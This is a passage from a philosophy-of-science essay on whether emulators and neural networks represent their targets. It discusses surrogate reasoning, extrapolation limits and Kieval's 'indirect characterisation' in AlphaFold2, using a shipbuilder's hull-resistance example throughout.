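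Another finding by Baer and colleagues is harder to reconcile with accounts of understanding as an ability. Some participants predicted the AI's decisions accurately but described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI was using. Suppose an AI responds to the height of a peak in a graph, and nearly all the tall peaks are also wide. Someone who thinks the AI responds to width will predict almost every decision correctly but will get tall, narrow peaks wrong. Páez could reply that understanding also requires the ability to work out what the AI would do in other circumstances, which this person lacks. That is a good reply, but it means that forward simulation alone can't establish understanding, and experimenters need to include cases where the rival patterns predict different decisions.

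Results like these cannot settle what a surrogate represents. The experimenters tell participants which model the tree or the highlighting is about, and this can count as fixing the target on every account in this debate that gives users a role. The house-price study comes closest to separating the possible targets, because participants estimate the AI's prediction and the true price separately. Someone who improves only at estimating the AI's prediction has learned about the AI and not about houses, but the explanation was about the AI whatever anyone learned from it.

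Failures are also hard to interpret. If patients can't predict f with a decision tree in front of them, a follower of Suárez can say that the tree has the capacity to support inferences and that these patients are not yet competent to draw them, though they might be with more training. This reply may sometimes be true, but it is available after any failure. The user testing that Páez demands is a real test only if developers decide beforehand who the users are, how much training they will get, and what they should be able to do.

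## Whether neural networks and emulators represent the world

People extract a decision tree from an opaque model to understand it, but they train an *emulator*, a fast learned model that reproduces the output of a slow simulation, to save time. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* warns that emulators can make it even harder to see how inputs affect results, because they add another layer of approximation. Scientists also train networks directly on measurements. In both cases they draw conclusions about the world from a model whose workings they can't follow, which tests how little a pragmatic account can require of a representation.

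### Standing in for a simulation

A shipbuilder could simulate the water around a hull on a computer instead of towing a model through a tank. If each run takes two hours, trying 10,000 hull shapes would take more than two years. The builder could instead simulate 500 shapes in about six weeks and train a neural network to reproduce the results from the hulls' dimensions. The network can then estimate the result for any new shape in a fraction of a second.

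Is the network a model of the simulation, of the ship, or of both? Suppose that for one hull the network gives a resistance of 143,000 newtons and the simulation gives 145,000, and that the finished ship turns out to meet 142,000. The errors add up as follows:

network − ship = (network − simulation) + (simulation − ship)

1,000 = −2,000 + 3,000

A programmer studying how the simulation responds to different hulls cares about the gap of 2,000 newtons, while a builder choosing an engine cares about the gap of 1,000. More training might bring the network's figure up to 145,000, which would suit the programmer but triple the builder's error.

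Representation is not transitive, so the network does not represent the ship merely because it represents a simulation that represents the ship. Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, gives the example of a photograph of a painting of an orchard. The photograph preserves much of the information in the painting, but Duede says it represents the painting and not the orchard. That seems right for a photograph in an auction catalogue. But a farmer who uses the photograph to replant the orchard is using it to represent the orchard. If the painter had moved a tree to improve the composition, the photograph would be inaccurate for the farmer's purpose, though still accurate for the auctioneer's.

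The builder likewise makes the network represent the ship by using it to draw conclusions about the ship. But unless someone has tested the network against real ships, the builder can trust the network's figure only if the network closely matches the simulation for this hull and the simulation closely matches real ships.

The second condition is easy to forget, especially when an emulator's output includes a margin of error. *Surrogate-Based Bayesian Inference* (2026) defines this margin as uncertainty about the simulation's underlying result and distinguishes it from random variation in the simulation's output. Suppose the uncertainty has a standard deviation of 3,000 newtons and the random variation, which is independent of it, has one of 4,000. The combined standard deviation is √(3,000² + 4,000²) = 5,000 newtons. The builder can use this number to judge how far a run of the simulation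 might fall from the network's figure, but not how accurately the simulation represents the sea.

*Position* (2024), which asks whether machine learning is good or bad for the natural sciences, warns that emulators of physical simulations amplify confirmation bias. For example, researchers might rerun the slow simulation when an emulator's result surprises them but accept the result when they expected it.

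Climate emulators can have different targets, depending on how scientists use them. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change defines emulation as "reproducing the behavior of complex, process-based models" by simpler means. *How Can Machine Learning Emulators Best Support Climate Science?* (2026) quotes this definition and distinguishes *replication*, in which an emulator replaces part of a climate model, from *extension*, in which it also performs other tasks, such as correcting the climate model's biases. In replication, any difference from the climate model is an error. When an emulator corrects biases, some differences are intended, and its developers have to check them against observations.

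### Networks that agree on the training data

Rowan (2026), in *From inverse problems to neural operators*, approaches these questions as an engineer. Rowan's main example is an equation for a mixture that separates into two phases:

κ∇²u + σu(1 − u²) + f = 0

Here f is the amount of a substance added at each point, and u describes the resulting state of the mixture. The first term represents the substance spreading out, and the second represents the mixture moving towards one phase or the other. Engineers have to measure the constants κ and σ, which set the strength of these two effects.

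Nobody can solve most equations of this kind exactly, so engineers compute approximate solutions. Rowan follows the common practice of letting the computed solution stand in for the real system, so the task is to capture the computed solution's behaviour. Rowan acknowledges that how well this captures the behaviour of a real mixture depends on how accurate the equation is.

In a one-dimensional test, Rowan trained ten networks from different random starting points on noiseless data for each of three input ranges. In each case, the networks agreed inside the training range but tended to diverge outside it. When their predictions differ, at most one can be right, and nothing in the training data shows which.

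A model can also fail outside the range of its data even when those data determine it completely. Suppose the true relation is y = x² and an engineer fits a straight line to the values at x = 0, 1 and 2. There is a single best-fitting line, y = 2x − 1/3. At x = 10 it gives about 19.7, but the correct value is 100.

Rowan concludes that a learned model works beyond its training data only if the data determine its parameters and its mathematical form matches that of the process behind the data. A modeller would therefore need to know the rough form of the equation and estimate only details, such as κ and σ, from the data. "Only if" seems slightly too strong, because Rowan counts a model as successful if its errors stay within a chosen tolerance over a chosen range, and a network of the wrong form might do that by luck, though nobody could rely on it.

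A network needs this to be accurate in unfamiliar cases, but it can be a model without it. Rowan's view is close to Suárez's, on which something becomes a model by letting people draw inferences about a target. All ten networks allow such inferences. A builder who only considers hulls within the range of the original 500 may not need more than that.

### Whether the parts of a network have to mean something

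A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by *weights*, adds the products, and passes on a result. Training adjusts the weights, often many millions of them, until the network's outputs are close to the desired ones.

In 2022 the philosopher Florian Boge argued that the insides of a neural network lack the meaning that surrogate reasoning requires. In the physics teacher's formula for a spring, k stands for stiffness, so a student who doubles k learns that a spring twice as stiff has a period about 29 per cent shorter. By contrast, if the shipbuilder doubled one weight in the network, the output might change, but nobody could say what change in the ship the doubled weight corresponded to.

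Size is only part of what makes neural networks hard to interpret. Kieval (2026), in *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation*, notes that a statistical model with very many terms can still be interpretable if it adds them up, because each term has its own role. In a network, one unit may respond to several unrelated things, and its effect depends on what the other units are doing. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) calls interpreting networks with billions of parameters an unsolved problem.

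Duede agrees that we have no good reason to think the inner parts of a network stand for parts of the world, but thinks the network represents its target anyway. People read its inputs and outputs as states of the target, such as a hull's length and resistance. Duede compares networks to highly idealised models such as the lattice gas, in which physicists represent a fluid as points moving on a grid. The model can reproduce large-scale patterns of flow, although real water contains no grid.

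Duede thinks part of the confusion comes from the word "representation". Machine learning researchers use it for patterns of activity inside a network that help the network do its task, but calling a pattern a representation doesn't show that it stands for anything in the world. One group trained a network to predict the energy of forming chemical compounds and found that its first layer grouped elements by their place in the periodic table. They concluded that the network was learning chemistry, but Duede thinks this assumes what it was supposed to establish.

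That verdict is a little harsh, since the grouping shows that information about the elements is present. But *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) sets a higher standard for calling such a pattern a representation. The pattern must carry information, the network must use it, and the pattern must be able to misrepresent.

Even a pattern that passed all three tests might not represent anything *for scientists*. Astobiza distinguishes *imposed* representations, such as maps and equations, which people make for their own use, from *intrinsic* ones, which arise within a brain or an artificial network and guide what happens later in the same system. Suárez's account is about the imposed kind. Kieval similarly says that the network itself, not the scientist, is the user of its internal representations. So discovering what a network's units respond to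 does not settle whether the whole network is a scientist's model of a ship.

### Sullivan: networks as toy models

Sullivan (2023), in *Do ML models represent their targets?*, gives networks a more ambitious role than Duede does, comparing them to toy models such as Schelling's chessboard. Segregation is inevitable in Schelling's model. Real cities are very unlike the chessboard, but the right interpretation turns this result into the weaker, true claim that a city whose residents have mild preferences is *susceptible* to segregation. Sullivan takes this approach from Nguyen, whose work with Frigg on keys has the same purpose.

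The main example is a network that classifies photographs of skin as showing melanoma or not. Its developers shrank each photograph to 299 by 299 pixels and turned it into lists of numbers for red, green and blue. Critics had suggested that such distortions undermine the claim that the network represents moles. Sullivan replies with Nguyen's example of a photograph of Barack Obama with the colours inverted. It looks less like Obama than an ordinary photograph does, but anyone who knows how to reverse the inversion can draw the same conclusions from both.

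This answers the complaint about resized pictures well, because the developers know exactly how they changed them. The weights are harder to account for, and Sullivan proposes two steps that don't require individual weights to stand for anything. The first uses an interpretability method to identify features that the network relied on, such as certain differences in pigment. The second connects these features to the world, for instance through the claim that such differences may indicate melanoma.

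Sullivan admits that nobody may know the right interpretation for a given network, but treats this as separate from whether the network resembles its target. The two problems are separate, but this does not help much on a pragmatic account, because users can't follow an interpretation that nobody has. Kieval similarly objects that scientists take toy models apart and let the parts stand for things, but mostly just read the output of networks. Methods that reveal which features a network uses explain the network, but don't necessarily give anyone a model of moles to reason with.

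Sullivan also offers a second defence that does not depend on any theory of representation. The simplest networks treat their input variables as independent of one another, which is an idealisation when the variables affect each other. On this approach, scientists should ask whether such idealisations prevent them from understanding the target, and look for outside evidence that connects the network to the target. Without that evidence, a network may show only how something could work.

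Rowbottom et al. (2024) argue in *Does the no miracles argument apply to AI* that if the success of scientific theories is a good reason to think them true, the success of some AI systems is a good reason to think that they accurately represent important aspects of their targets. Rowan's ten networks suggest a limit to this argument. All ten succeeded on the same data, but their outputs differed on everything beyond it, so their success supports their accuracy only in the cases where they have succeeded.

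### Kieval and the five entitlements

Kieval argues that a *generic* network, one that its developers designed without using knowledge of the target, does not represent its target on any account that explains representation by a relation such as similarity or denotation. Those accounts rely on people interpreting the model's structure, and users of generic networks don't interpret it. They reason only in what Kieval calls the *bare form*: the model yields a certain result, so a certain claim about the target is true.

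Kieval then considers the five entitlements that Khalifa, Millson and Risjord require for a justified conclusion. The shipbuilder's network can serve as an example.

Kieval counts *derivation* as met because the network calculates the result itself. The case is unusual because the output, "143,000 newtons", is already the conclusion, so the builder has no further reasoning to do.

Following Sullivan's work on idealisation, Kieval holds that developers secure *relevance* when they choose the network's design and prepare its data. They can also secure *measurement* by choosing input variables and sampling the data well.

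Kieval says that neural networks generally lack *characterisation*, a plausible reading of the model's elements. On this account, all five entitlements are necessary, so a generic network does not represent its target.

Kieval does not separately assess the last entitlement, *no defeaters*, and whether it holds would depend on the case. Duede mentions that a network might recognise eagles by the blurred backgrounds common in wildlife photographs. Learning this would undermine anyone's trust in its results for eagles photographed in other settings.

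The verdict on characterisation seems too simple. Kieval notes that nobody can justify a measurement without some interpretation of the variables. If the measurement is justified, then somebody must have characterised at least the inputs and outputs. The builder has done this by reading one input as the length of a hull, so characterisation is partly met. Khalifa and colleagues could still say that characterisation must extend further into the model, but they would have to say how far, since nobody faults the builder's wooden scale model for having a grain that stands for nothing.

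### The reply open to Suárez

Suárez does not require these entitlements. Kieval explains that Suárez could count any practice of using one object to draw conclusions about another as surrogate reasoning. On this reply, it is a fact about the history of science that scientists have usually reasoned by interpreting the parts of their models, and a practice with different rules could also count. Kieval credits correspondence with Suárez for showing how viable the reply is, and finds some support for it in Suárez's 2024 book.

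If reading off an answer is enough for surrogate reasoning, very little may be left of the idea of a model. Suppose the builder knows a shipwright who can look at the plans of a hull and guess its resistance to within 2 per cent. The shipwright says "143,000 newtons", and the builder concludes that the ship will meet about that much resistance. This inference has the bare form of surrogate reasoning, and its conclusion is specific and well supported. But the shipwright is an expert whom the builder consults, not a model of the ship, and it is then hard to say why the network is a model and the shipwright is not.

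Suárez could appeal to his other condition, representational force, since nobody uses the shipwright to stand for a ship. He could also point out that the builder can do more with the network than get a single answer. The builder can investigate it by lengthening the hull a metre at a time and recording the resistance at each length, much as earlier builders investigated a scale model by towing it at different speeds. I think this second reply is better, because it keeps the idea that people learn about a target by studying its model. It works less well if the builder questions the shipwright about one length after another.

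Kieval dislikes both options. If we insist on all five entitlements, we have to deny that a large class of successful scientific tools represent anything. If we drop them, we change what philosophers have meant by "surrogate reasoning".

### Building theory into a network

Kieval's way out is to look at how developers design networks for particular problems. AlphaFold2, a system that predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its sequence of amino acids, is the main example. Its developers built in a constraint from geometry, the *triangle inequality*. For any three amino acids A, B and C,

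d(A, C) ≤ d(A, B) + d(B, C),

where d is the distance between two of them. If A is 0.5 nanometres from B, and B is 0.7 from C, then A and C can be at most 1.2 nanometres apart. A network that estimated each distance separately might give 1.5, which is impossible for any three points in space.

Kieval calls such choices *indirect characterisation*. The developers still can't say what the weights stand for, but they have used their knowledge of the target to limit what the network can learn. This gives them some reason, which later evidence could overturn, to think the network has learned real structure in proteins and not accidents of the data. For Kieval, this separates a network that represents its target from one that merely predicts it well.

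Rowan's argument supports the general idea, since it also makes success in new cases depend on what modellers know in advance. But Rowan requires modellers to know much more than Kieval does, since the triangle inequality rules out some wrong answers but doesn't supply the form of any equation for how proteins fold. Freeborn (2026), in *Why Unification Is Conditional in Deep Learning*, gives another reason to constrain networks. Training usually finds a patchwork of local solutions first, and once the predictions are good enough, there is little pressure to replace it with a single, more general solution. More unified solutions typically emerge only when something strongly favours simplicity.

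It is less clear how many networks would pass Kieval's test. Termine, Ratti and Facchini (2025) argue in *Machine Learning and Theory-Ladenness* that building machine-learning models in science mostly does not depend on theories of the subject matter. Kieval says the most successful networks tend to have task-specific designs. Both could be right, in which case most networks in science would not be representations on Kieval's account, though many of the best-known ones would be.

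The proposal is more convincing about trust than about representation. The triangle inequality holds for cities and chairs as well as amino acids, so it can't be what makes AlphaFold2's output about a protein. Kieval also describes the support a design provides as stronger or weaker, and it is hard to see why representation should begin at some point on that scale. Suppose the shipbuilder has two networks, a generic one and one with Froude's rule for wave resistance built in. The builder has better reason to trust the second on an unusually long hull. But if the generic network's estimate for that hull is 40 per cent too low, the network is wrong about the hull, which means it must represent it.

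Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, takes a more favorable view of networks, but considers the network's understanding rather than the scientist's. On Freeborn's account, a system understands a property of its target if it contains an adequate internal model that tracks real regularities, has stable links to the target, and supports reliable prediction. Freeborn thinks current networks often meet this standard but fall short of the ideal of scientific understanding, partly because they unify what they learn only weakly. A builder could therefore use a network that understands hulls in this sense without learning anything from it about why one hull meets less resistance than another.

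Some networks may not yet have a definite target. Motesharei (2026), in *Exploration Before Representation*, argues that scientists often use machine learning to explore a range of possibilities and put off the question of what the model represents. Motesharei would judge such models by how robust and well calibrated they are and how much useful research they lead to. This fits a pragmatic account, because a network can be useful before anyone has decided what to use it to represent.
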